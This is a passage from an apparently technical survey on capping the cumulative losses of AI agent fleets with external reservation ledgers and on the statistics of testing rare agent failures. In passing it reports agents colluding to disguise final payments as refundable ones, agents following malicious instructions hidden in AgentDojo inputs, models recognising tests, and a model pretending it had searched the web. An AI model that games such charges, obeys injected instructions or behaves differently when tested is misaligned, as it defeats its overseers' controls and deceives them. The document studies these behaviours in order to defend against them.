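A reservation has to end somehow, but cancelling it when no reply arrives in time can bring the overspending back. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator has permission for two payments and gives one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and reassigns A's permission to B, which pays again. Then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments with permission for two.

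Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the reservation until there is proof of what happened. If the payment went through, the ledger confirms the cost. If the payment service can show that the payment did not go through and never will, the ledger returns the money to the budget. If nobody can find out, the ledger permanently writes off the amount. *Agent libOS* likewise charges the maximum when it has no better measurement.

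Stopping an agent doesn't recall a payment either. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*, describe a business that pauses its hotel-booking agent after a $200 payment gets no reply. The payment may still be in a queue and go through minutes later, or it may already have gone through. Before the business can close its books, it has to know whether any more payments can happen and which ones did. Nandi and colleagues prove that a payment service can settle both questions if it does the following:

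1. It records each payment before giving it any authority to run.
2. When the books are due to close, it blocks new records and new authority in one step, which fixes the list of payments.
3. It waits until every payment on the list has either gone through or permanently lost its authority.
4. It collects a truthful outcome for each.

After step 3 no more money can leave, but the business may still not know how much it has spent. A daily budget therefore can't simply clear its reservations at midnight. Any payment still pending has to stay charged to one day or the other. The proof that no more money can leave assumes that every payment goes through this service. If someone else in the company can pay with a second set of credentials, checking the list won't reveal it.

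### Interleaved questions in differential privacy

A result in differential privacy may seem to make simultaneous use harmless. It concerns private programs that answer a series of questions and keep a hidden state between them. For example, a program might tell an analyst which of many counts exceed a threshold, using the same secret, noisy threshold throughout. In *concurrent composition*, an analyst has several such programs open and can use one program's answer to choose a question for another, then return to the first. This is harder to analyse than running the programs in turn, because each program's later questions can depend on what the others have revealed.

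Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, prove that the interleaving costs nothing extra. Any filter or odometer that is valid for programs with a single output is also valid here, including those based on advanced composition. Three programs with *ε* of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 have a total privacy loss of at most 1, however the analyst mixes the questions. The result has several conditions:

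- Each program must keep its own guarantee against every possible series of questions.
- The programs must draw their random noise independently.
- The number of messages must be finite.
- The filter must charge a program's whole *ε* when the analyst opens it, and not question by question.

The proof for ordinary differential privacy shows that, for any two neighbouring datasets, someone could imitate such a program by drawing one private output at the start and computing every answer from it, without using the data again. The answers then reveal nothing beyond that one output, so the order of the questions cannot matter.

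This does not remove the race, because the theorem's filter is a single program that handles one message at a time. Suppose a company runs two copies of the filter on different servers, and each copy's record shows 0.5 of the budget left. Both could let an analyst open a program with *ε* = 0.5, and the true total would exceed the budget by 0.5. The theorem assumes the record is correct, and keeping it correct still requires shares, locks or reservations.

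The theorem also does not help with financial losses that have a common cause. Nobody can make the losses of fifty purchasing agents in one market independent of each other, the way the designer of a private program can make its noise independent of every other program's.

### A budget for fifty purchasing agents

*The Irreversibility Budget*, which Mohammadi wrote with Laurent Bindschaedler, uses reservations to control the fleet of purchasing agents from the simulated buying rush described at the start. The simulation has 1,000 time steps. Each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing an order in a quiet step, which rises to 1 in 20 for the 50 steps after the price alert. On average, the fleet proposes about 24 orders in the quiet steps and 125 in the rush. A typical order is for about $15,000, and the company can recover an average of 75% of the price if it reverses an order.

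A pricing service outside the agents sets the charge for each order so that the loss, after any recovery, has only a 5% chance of exceeding it. In the simulation the charge is 52% of the price, so a $15,000 order carries a charge of $7,800, although the average loss is $3,750. The service classifies each action from the tool and the request, so an agent cannot pass off a final payment as a refundable one. If the service can't classify an action, it applies the charge for the most expensive kind that might fit.

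The system then decides whether to admit the order:

1. The pricing service sets the charge *c*.
2. The system looks at the agent's own ledger, the ledger of the workflow it belongs to, and the company's ledger. If the reserved amounts, the confirmed amounts and *c* add up to more than the budget in any of the three, it refuses the order.
3. Otherwise it reserves *c* in all three and lets the order go ahead.

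Steps 2 and 3 happen as one indivisible operation, which prevents the race. When the order is complete, the system confirms the charge. If the agent cancels the order, the system releases the reservation. In a speed test, reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second. The test kept everything in one computer's memory. A real ledger would be slower because it has to save its entries and stay consistent across machines.

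With the shared budget, losses averaged about 0.48 times the company's $250,000 tolerance at every fleet size, and none of 300 runs with fifty agents exceeded the tolerance. Without it, losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance with fifty agents and 48 times with a thousand. The 0.48 follows from the chosen numbers, because a full ledger holds charges of 52% of the price while losses average 25% of the price, a ratio of 25 to 52.

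Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a *circuit breaker*, which stops all the agents once their losses reach the tolerance. The breaker can measure a loss only after the company has bought the goods. When it received loss data immediately, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 steps, as long as the rush itself, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no shared control.

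These figures all come from simulation, and no company has run the system. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that the simulation overstates the system's safety, because they built the correct charges into it, whereas a real pricing service would have to estimate them. It also overstates how much work the system would refuse, because the simulated ledger never returned the unused part of a charge.

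### The work that the budget refuses

Before the alert, the budget admitted all ordinary orders, but during the rush it admitted only 14%. Once the money was spent, ordinary orders also had to wait until the budget renewed, even though the rush was over.

A larger budget lets more orders through but gives less protection. If the company sets the budget for charges at twice its tolerance, losses average about 0.96 times the tolerance when the ledger is full, so an unlucky run can easily exceed the tolerance, as up to a third of the simulated runs did. Halving the budget still let 93% of ordinary orders through.

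Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that a separate, audited allowance worked better. When the budget ran out, a person or office with authority could approve up to 50 more orders in each period. This let 93% of the orders after the rush go ahead and added $75,000 of exposure, which the company had knowingly accepted.

Any budget that renews after a fixed time has a weakness, because an attacker can spread a campaign over several periods and get a new budget in each. An attacker who did this over three periods got 72% of the campaign through. Adding a single fixed limit across all three periods either shut down the work or made no difference.

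### When the charges are wrong

Like the earlier stopping rule, this ledger caps losses only if the charges are high enough. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed a problem. When they set the charges four times too high, only 5% of the proposed business, by value, went through. The company would soon notice that charges were too high, so it is safer to start high and lower them as receipts show what was lost.

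Charging different kinds of action differently is worth the effort. On a mixture of refundable and final payments, a ledger that charged the two kinds differently allowed 1.8 times as much business as one that charged every payment in full. But different charges give agents a reason to disguise their actions. When colluding agents got final payments treated as refundable, they moved $1 million, and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance.

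The most serious failure had a shared cause. In one test, the rush also made purchases harder to undo, so the company could recover only 25% of the price instead of 75%. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the ledger showed a total within budget. If each order is charged at 52% of its price, a budget of $250,000 allows about $481,000 of orders. If all of them fall in the rush and lose 75%, the company loses $361,000.

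Raising the charges when a rush begins works only if the system detects the rush almost immediately. With a delay of five steps in a rush of fifty, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance. With a delay of ten, the detector did not help.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested whether agents act together by analysing 38,452 recorded runs of language-model agents from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. On 165 customer-service tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, the agents chose the same outside actions, such as refunds and deletions, far more often than chance would predict. Some of this agreement is expected, because agents that do the same task properly will take similar actions. The AgentDojo results are more worrying. This benchmark hides a malicious instruction in material that agents read while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that shared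 one such instruction took the same outside action, and the share was at least 48% for each of the 35 instructions analysed.

The runs support the assumption that a shared trigger can make many agents act alike. They don't show how much money the agents would lose or how much worse recovery would be in a real rush.

### Why value-at-risk can miss a pool of losses

The 52% charge is a *value-at-risk*. At the 95% level, value-at-risk is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Banks have long used this measure, but adding the values-at-risk of separate losses can badly understate the value-at-risk of their total.

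Suppose an agent signs two independent contracts, each with a 3% chance of losing $100,000 and a 97% chance of losing nothing. Each contract's value-at-risk at the 95% level is zero, because its chance of a loss is below 5%. But the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97 = 5.91%, which is above 5%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is $100,000. A ledger that added up each contract's value-at-risk would show a total of zero. It would still show zero after fifty such contracts, when the chance of at least one failure is 78% and the average total loss is $150,000.

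*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one contract, a loss of $100,000 fills 3 of those 5 percentage points and a loss of zero fills the other 2, which gives $60,000. For the pair, both contracts fail in 0.09% of cases, and a single failure fills the remaining 4.91 points:

(0.09 × $200,000 + 4.91 × $100,000) ÷ 5 = $101,800.

| Charge based on | One contract | Two charges added | The pair measured together |
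|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk, 95% | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | $60,000 | $120,000 | $101,800 |
| Worst case | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

With expected shortfall, the separate charges add up to more than the pair needs. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) shows that they can never add up to less. In 100 days of records for two activities, the total loss on the five worst days for both together cannot exceed the sum of the losses on each activity's own five worst days, however closely the two are connected. The paper gives the example of a bank with several branches. If each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, a regulator should be able to trust that the whole bank does too, but value-at-risk does not guarantee this.

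Value-at-risk can also reward splitting. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* notes that value-at-risk may give a large firm a reason to divide into two smaller ones, because their separate figures can add up to less than the original firm's. An agent could likewise replace a contract that has a 6% chance of losing $100,000 with two that each have a 3% chance of losing that amount, which would reduce its charge from $100,000 to zero.

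If a set of actions is fixed in advance and their charges, based on expected shortfall, add up to no more than the budget, then the average total loss in the worst 5% of cases is within the budget, and the chance of exceeding it is at most 5%. An agent that chooses later actions after seeing earlier results can get around this limit, as it can other limits that depend on a whole distribution of losses. Charges based on worst-case loss keep the total within the budget even for such an agent.

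Neither value-at-risk nor expected shortfall protects the company if it measures losses only in quiet times. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler used value-at-risk because operators know it, and their design works with other measures. The same simulated losses give the following charges, assuming that the company fills its $250,000 budget with orders in a rush that lose 75% of their price:

| Charge based on | Share of price | Orders admitted | Loss in the rush |
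|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk, 95% | 52% | $481,000 | $361,000 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | about 60% | $420,000 | $315,000 |
| Worst case | 100% | $250,000 | $188,000 |

Only the worst-case charge keeps the loss within $250,000, but it allows about half as much business. The company could use worst-case charges for rare actions that could ruin it, and expected shortfall for routine ones. The records used to set both kinds of charge should include bad periods.

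### Losses that a larger fleet cannot spread

As the earlier figures for correlated refunds showed, a larger fleet does not spread losses that have a shared cause. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse a fleet in which each agent has its own independent losses, averaging *μ*, and a shared fault with probability *p* costs every agent a further *M*. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

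*Mp*/(1 − *τ*) + *μ*,

where *τ* is the confidence level, such as 95%, and *p* is at most 1 − *τ*. Without the shared fault, it would approach *μ*.

Suppose the retailer's sessions refund $5 on average, and there is a 1% chance on any day that a faulty update adds $40 to every refund. The average is then $5.40 per session, but the expected shortfall per session approaches $5 + $40 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = $13, and adding sessions does not bring it below that. For 10,000 sessions, the expected shortfall is $130,000, compared with an average of $54,000.

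Mixing models from different companies is only a partial remedy. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weaker models from the same company. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents can create a shared risk even without a common model, if they copy one another more when conditions are bad. They conclude that the part of the risk that all agents share can be lowered only by measures taken beforehand, such as removing a dangerous ability or reducing the number of agents that one fault can reach. A budget with worst-case charges is one such measure, because it limits how much the agents can have at stake when a fault occurs.

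### Using up the budget on purpose

Reservations make it easier for an attacker to shut down a service by using up its budget. If the retailer's agent reserves $50 at the start of each session, someone who opens 400 chats ties up the whole $20,000 without receiving any money, and no other customer can get a refund. An agent can cause the same problem without an attacker if it reserves money early in case none is left later.

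Web browsers face this problem on a much larger scale. A planned web standard would let advertisers measure whether their adverts lead to purchases, while each browser limits how much the measurements reveal about its user. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can register web addresses and use the system. In one of its examples, each address can use at most 0.5 from a shared budget of 4. A malicious site could use up the budget in one visit by sending the visitor through eight addresses in a row, and honest shops would then get empty reports.

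Limiting the number of requests doesn't solve this, because most honest requests use none of the budget. A limit over a short period stops a sudden attack but not a slow one. Tholoniat and colleagues instead give each site that shows adverts or sells goods its own quota, and let each deliberate user action, such as a click, bring only two or three new sites into the system. An attacker then needs many real users to take many such actions, and extra web addresses alone help little. The draft standard has adopted this method.

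The retailer can do the same by reserving budget only after a caller has identified a paid order that is still eligible for a refund. Orders cost money, so placing 400 of them is much harder than opening 400 chats. Sub-budgets also help. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, one rogue workflow reduced another to 48% of its normal work. Capping the rogue workflow at 60% of the shared budget raised that to 89%.

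Reservations should also expire after a delay, but only if the agent has not sent the payment. Once it has, releasing the money because time has passed would repeat the coordinator's mistake with worker A.

A refusal can reveal information. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that when several parties have their own budgets and also share a common one, one party can learn more than its own budget allows. Suppose many advertisers make a first measurement and ask a second question only if the result is high. The common budget then runs out more often when the true figure is high, so a newcomer whose question gets no answer has some evidence that the figure is high. They therefore recommend relying on the guarantee that covers all parties together. The retailer's limit on disclosures has a similar leak. If the agent tells a stranger that a customer's record has reached its limit, the stranger learns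 that other people have been asking about that customer. It would be better for the agent to give the same reply to every unverified caller it refuses, whatever the reason.

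## Testing whether a limit holds over many runs

An operator can test a ledger like any other program, for example by leaving $50 in the refund budget, having 70 sessions request $50 at once, and checking that only one gets the money. Limits on rare failures are harder to test, because the amount the ledger deducts for each session depends on the agent's failure rate, and the only evidence of that rate is often a test in which the agent never failed.

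### What a clean test rules out

Setting (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance that *N* independent runs all pass, to 5% and solving for the failure rate *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to a rule that lets an agent act without approval after ten clean runs, and finds that its failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. For the retailer's 10,000 sessions a day, the formula gives:

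| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate | Chance of any failure in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | Over 99.99% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 days | 9.5% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 days | 1% |

To support a claim that the risk over *M* sessions is at most some small *q*, a tester needs about 3*M*/*q* clean runs. For a 1% daily risk, the retailer needs 3 million, or 300 days of its ordinary traffic. The agent may well be much safer than this bound, but the tester can't show that with fewer runs.

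Tests of ordinary size are more useful for common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that, but passing all 520 would still allow a failure rate of 0.57%, or 57 failures a day for the retailer.

One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 1 in 630. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total with no second failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests simulated robots, recommends adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort, but with the ordinary formula it weakens the guarantee, for the same reason that watching a running total does. If a tester passes an agent after either 3,000 clean runs or 4,700 runs with one failure, an agent that fails once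 in 1,000 runs has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run fails in a way that no earlier run did. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can stop as soon as it falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method assumes that test inputs are independent draws from the same source as real ones. The bound leaves out failures that the test has already found, so the developer must fix those or count them separately.

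### Tests that repeat the same few tasks

Suppose a test of 3,000 runs consists of 100 tasks with 30 attempts at each. If the agent either always or never fails at a given task, repeating the task adds no information, so the test has only 100 independent results and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

When real agents repeat a task, they usually cause harm either every time or not at all. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks with a built-in opportunity for harm, such as leaking sensitive data, and used programs to check whether the harm had happened. A task counted only if the agent could complete a harmless version of it, so that an agent couldn't look safe by being incompetent. Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 19.1% of single runs. It caused harm at least once in four attempts 25.4% of the time, compared with the 57% expected if its runs had been independent.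 Out of 769 combinations of a task and the software running the agent, 574 had no harmful runs, 103 had four, and 92 had a mixture. A tester with a fixed number of runs should therefore usually add new tasks before repeating old ones.

Published results often make it hard to correct for this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report zero or near-zero results. One figure from OpenAI comes from repeated attempts at a single task, and one from Anthropic counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither figure counts independent runs. "0%" on its own is even less informative, because after rounding to the nearest percent it could mean a rate of almost 0.5%, or nearly 50 failures a day for the retailer.

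### Tests that do not resemble real use

Under the rule of ten clean runs, a human approves each action during the test, and this review ends once the agent passes. The operator needs to know how often the agent will fail without review, which the test does not measure.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

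Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore build their test from real conversations between users and an older model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They then use the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies as a forecast. These simulated conversations looked much more like real use to the model.

Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half. Its worst forecast was for how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. At the retailer's volume, the forecast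 rate would mean one case every six days, and the actual rate would mean three or four a day. Differences between the simulated environment and the real one caused most of the large errors.

Testing a new agent is harder when it has tools, because the test must not trigger real actions such as refunds. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies, giving it access to the original files and to records of past replies. Given one real run and one simulated run, a model picked the real one only about half the time.

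The method regenerates the end of one conversation at a time, so it can forecast a charge but not the combined effect of a series of sessions. It can also miss rare disasters. A million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

### Requiring every attempt to be safe

A benchmark can give an agent the same task several times and report how often all the attempts were safe. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) distinguishes *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. If nine out of ten attempts at a task were safe, half of the possible groups of five from those ten include the unsafe attempt, so the estimated *pass^5* for that task is 50%.

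*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 110 harmless office requests, five times each. In one request, a manager wants to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason off a calendar that the whole company can read. An attempt counted as safe if the agent did no harm, even if it stopped to ask a question.

GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. DeepSeek's model was safe at least once on 51.8% of the tasks and Gemini on 46.4%, so a test that counted only the best attempt would have ranked DeepSeek above Gemini. The initial tasks were ones on which another model had often acted unsafely, so these rates don't describe ordinary office work.

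A model judged the attempts and agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time. A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe attempts, independently each time, a perfectly safe agent would pass all five attempts on only 77% of tasks.

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how often they get all five attempts right. Suppose one refund agent makes a mistake one time in ten on every kind of request, while another is always wrong on a tenth of the kinds and always right on the rest. Both are right 90% of the time, but the first handles all five attempts correctly on 59% of requests and the second on 90%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy, by comparing the variation between runs with the most variation possible at the agent's accuracy. The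 more consistent agent isn't necessarily safer, because a fraudster who finds a request it always wrongly approves can repeat that request until a budget stops the refunds.

Five attempts are also far too few to test a limit on a whole deployment. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass all five 99.5% of the time. Raising an all-of-five score to a higher power doesn't give the score for 10,000 runs, because failures cluster on particular tasks.

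### Estimating failures that are too rare to meet

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that plain sampling takes around 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%. They reduced this number by looking for inputs that cause many failures. In school maths problems whose names and numbers could be swapped for others, a few values caused most of the errors. For one model, 82% of the errors on a problem about juggling balls involved the fraction 2/7.

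One method uses *importance sampling*, which means it learns which inputs are risky, tests those more often, and corrects for doing so. For example, if the test uses the input 2/7 ten times as often as real use would, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. It also showed that, of two models with over 99.9% accuracy on one problem, one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

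To make the correction, a tester must know how often each input occurs in real use. The retailer can estimate this for ordinary customers but not for fraudsters, who will choose whatever inputs work. The method also requires some observed failures. Kim and colleagues left out cases where a model failed too rarely, and the failure rates they measured were between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

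Other methods make failures more common during testing in different ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to the same query. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate the rate of a severe failure in stages. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level of severity, and a tenth of the prompts at each level reach the next, one prompt in 10,000 reaches the fourth. They estimated how often models produce extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so they warn that the results are not estimates of how often this happens in deployment.

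### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues forecast failures using a query's *elicitation probability*, which is its chance of producing a harmful answer. A query that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to give that answer.

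The more queries there are, the more dangerous the worst one is likely to be. Define *Q*(*n*) so that one query in *n* has an elicitation probability of at least *Q*(*n*). Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) often falls roughly as a power of *n*. They estimate that power from the ten most dangerous queries in a test and extrapolate to larger *n*.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The negative natural logarithm of that chance has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has about a 3% chance, and the worst in 100,000 about an 18% chance. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer to each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

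Jones and colleagues used results from 900 queries to forecast risks involving dangerous chemical and biological information at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, based on 1,000 queries, were typically wrong by a factor of about 20.

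A factor of ten is a large error for a budget. If the retailer's forecast is 1 in a million per session and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the daily risk is 9.5% rather than 1%. The forecasts also assume that test queries come from the same source as real ones, so they don't account for attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to deployments about 1,000 times the size of the test. The forecasts are best used as a warning to investigate a risk that the test did not reveal, and a valid charge based on one would need a wide safety margin.

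### Harm that takes several steps

Whether progress carries over between attempts can also affect what a clean test proves. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses dangerous tasks with several steps, where testers start the agent at each step separately.

Suppose a task has four steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds 1% of the time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing within 100 attempts. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is 1.8%.

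Suppose the agent failed all ten trials at each of the four steps. If each failure erases its progress, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, we can have that confidence for only 10 attempts. An agent without memory doesn't necessarily start over, because files it saved or accounts it opened may still exist in the next session.

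These results assume that no step is easier in deployment than it was in the test, whatever happened before. The test doesn't check this. If a hidden fault makes every step succeed in the same 1% of deployments and fail in the rest, testing each step separately would give an estimated success rate of 1 in 10,000 for a two-step task, when the actual rate is 1 in 100.

### Agents that build up memory

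An agent with memory may become riskier as it works, but a rise in violations over time doesn't prove that memory is the cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent with memory on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company, as it approached collapse. The agent's violations increased, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails became more frequent and more sensitive.

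To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without adding those requests to its memory, and also tested it with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent acted unsafely with memory but not without it, and the unsafe content came from memory. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient with details from another's records.

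In two fictional offices, the rate of such violations rose to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old material. For a system that kept only recent material, the rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the earlier interactions left most of the rise in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

They also tested agents that work directly on a developer's computer. When the agents had no unrelated work in memory, none of the 20 test requests led them to leak a password or other credential. With 20,000 tokens of routine work in memory, 10% to 35% of the requests did, depending on the model and software.

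These rates are higher than in ordinary use because the main office tests used requests that had already caused violations in a trial run. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The experiment compares the risk of the same request at different times and does not add up harm across episodes. It shows that the risk measured on a new agent can be too low an estimate after months of work. It doesn't show that memory makes agents less safe overall, because it doesn't count violations that memory prevented. For example, an agent that remembers what it has already told a caller might refuse to reveal one more field.

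### Prohibitions in a long session

Risk can also rise within one session. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports 4,416 trials in which 12 models investigated a simulated software fault under eight formatting rules. Three of the rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and the other five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The models had to write a long report after 5 to 25 turns of conversation.

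Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern, while the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed nearly all the rules throughout. The amount of text in the conversation predicted failures, but the number of turns had almost no effect of its own.

The formatting rules stood in for security rules because a program can check them exactly. No one has yet tested whether a ban on revealing passwords weakens at the same rate. Each trial was a single conversation, so the results can't show whether a limit holds across separate sessions. They do show that a failure rate measured in short sessions may understate the rate in long ones. Pasting a long history into every new session so that the agent can track a total might weaken the agent's other prohibitions.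 This is another reason to give the agent only the remaining budget.

### A checklist for claims about limits

Seven questions are useful for judging a claim that an agent stays within its limits. The example answers are for the retailer's limit on wrongful deletions.

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit:** what does the total cover? | One session | The whole deployment, including new versions, with a separate total for each customer |
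| **Window:** over what period, and what resets it? | 1% a day, which allows up to 97% a year | 1% a year, and a restart changes nothing |
| **Charge:** how much does each action count, and when is that decided? | The average failure rate with ordinary customers | An upper bound that also covers fraudsters, set before the action |
| **Dependence:** what could make many runs fail together? | The calculation assumes that nothing could | The charges add up without assuming independence and allow for faults that sessions share |
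| **Ledger:** who keeps it, and who can change it? | The agent, in its own notes | A component outside the agent, which reserves budget for parallel sessions and survives a crash |
| **At the limit:** what happens? | Staff receive a warning | The component blocks the deletion, and the customer goes to a human |
| **Evidence:** does it match the claimed scale? | 3,000 clean runs | Enough independent, realistic runs to support the charge, including tests of any human approver |

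The number of clean runs the retailer needs depends on its safeguards as well as the agent. If it relied on the agent alone, it would need about 1.1 billion clean runs to support a yearly risk of 1%. If it withholds the deletion tool from most sessions and uses a human approver, the earlier figure of about 22,000 clean runs is enough for the agent's part. The retailer must also test the approver with about 3,000 unauthorised requests, written to be as persuasive as the agent could make them, and the approver must reject every one.
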